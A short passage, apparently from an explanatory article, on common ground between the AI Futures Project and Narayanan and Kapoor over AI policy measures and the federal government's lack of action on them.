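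The two sides agree on more than their public argument suggests. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies," and both sides want transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their later essay that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on the measures both sides support, so the dispute over which risks come first seems unlikely to explain the delay.
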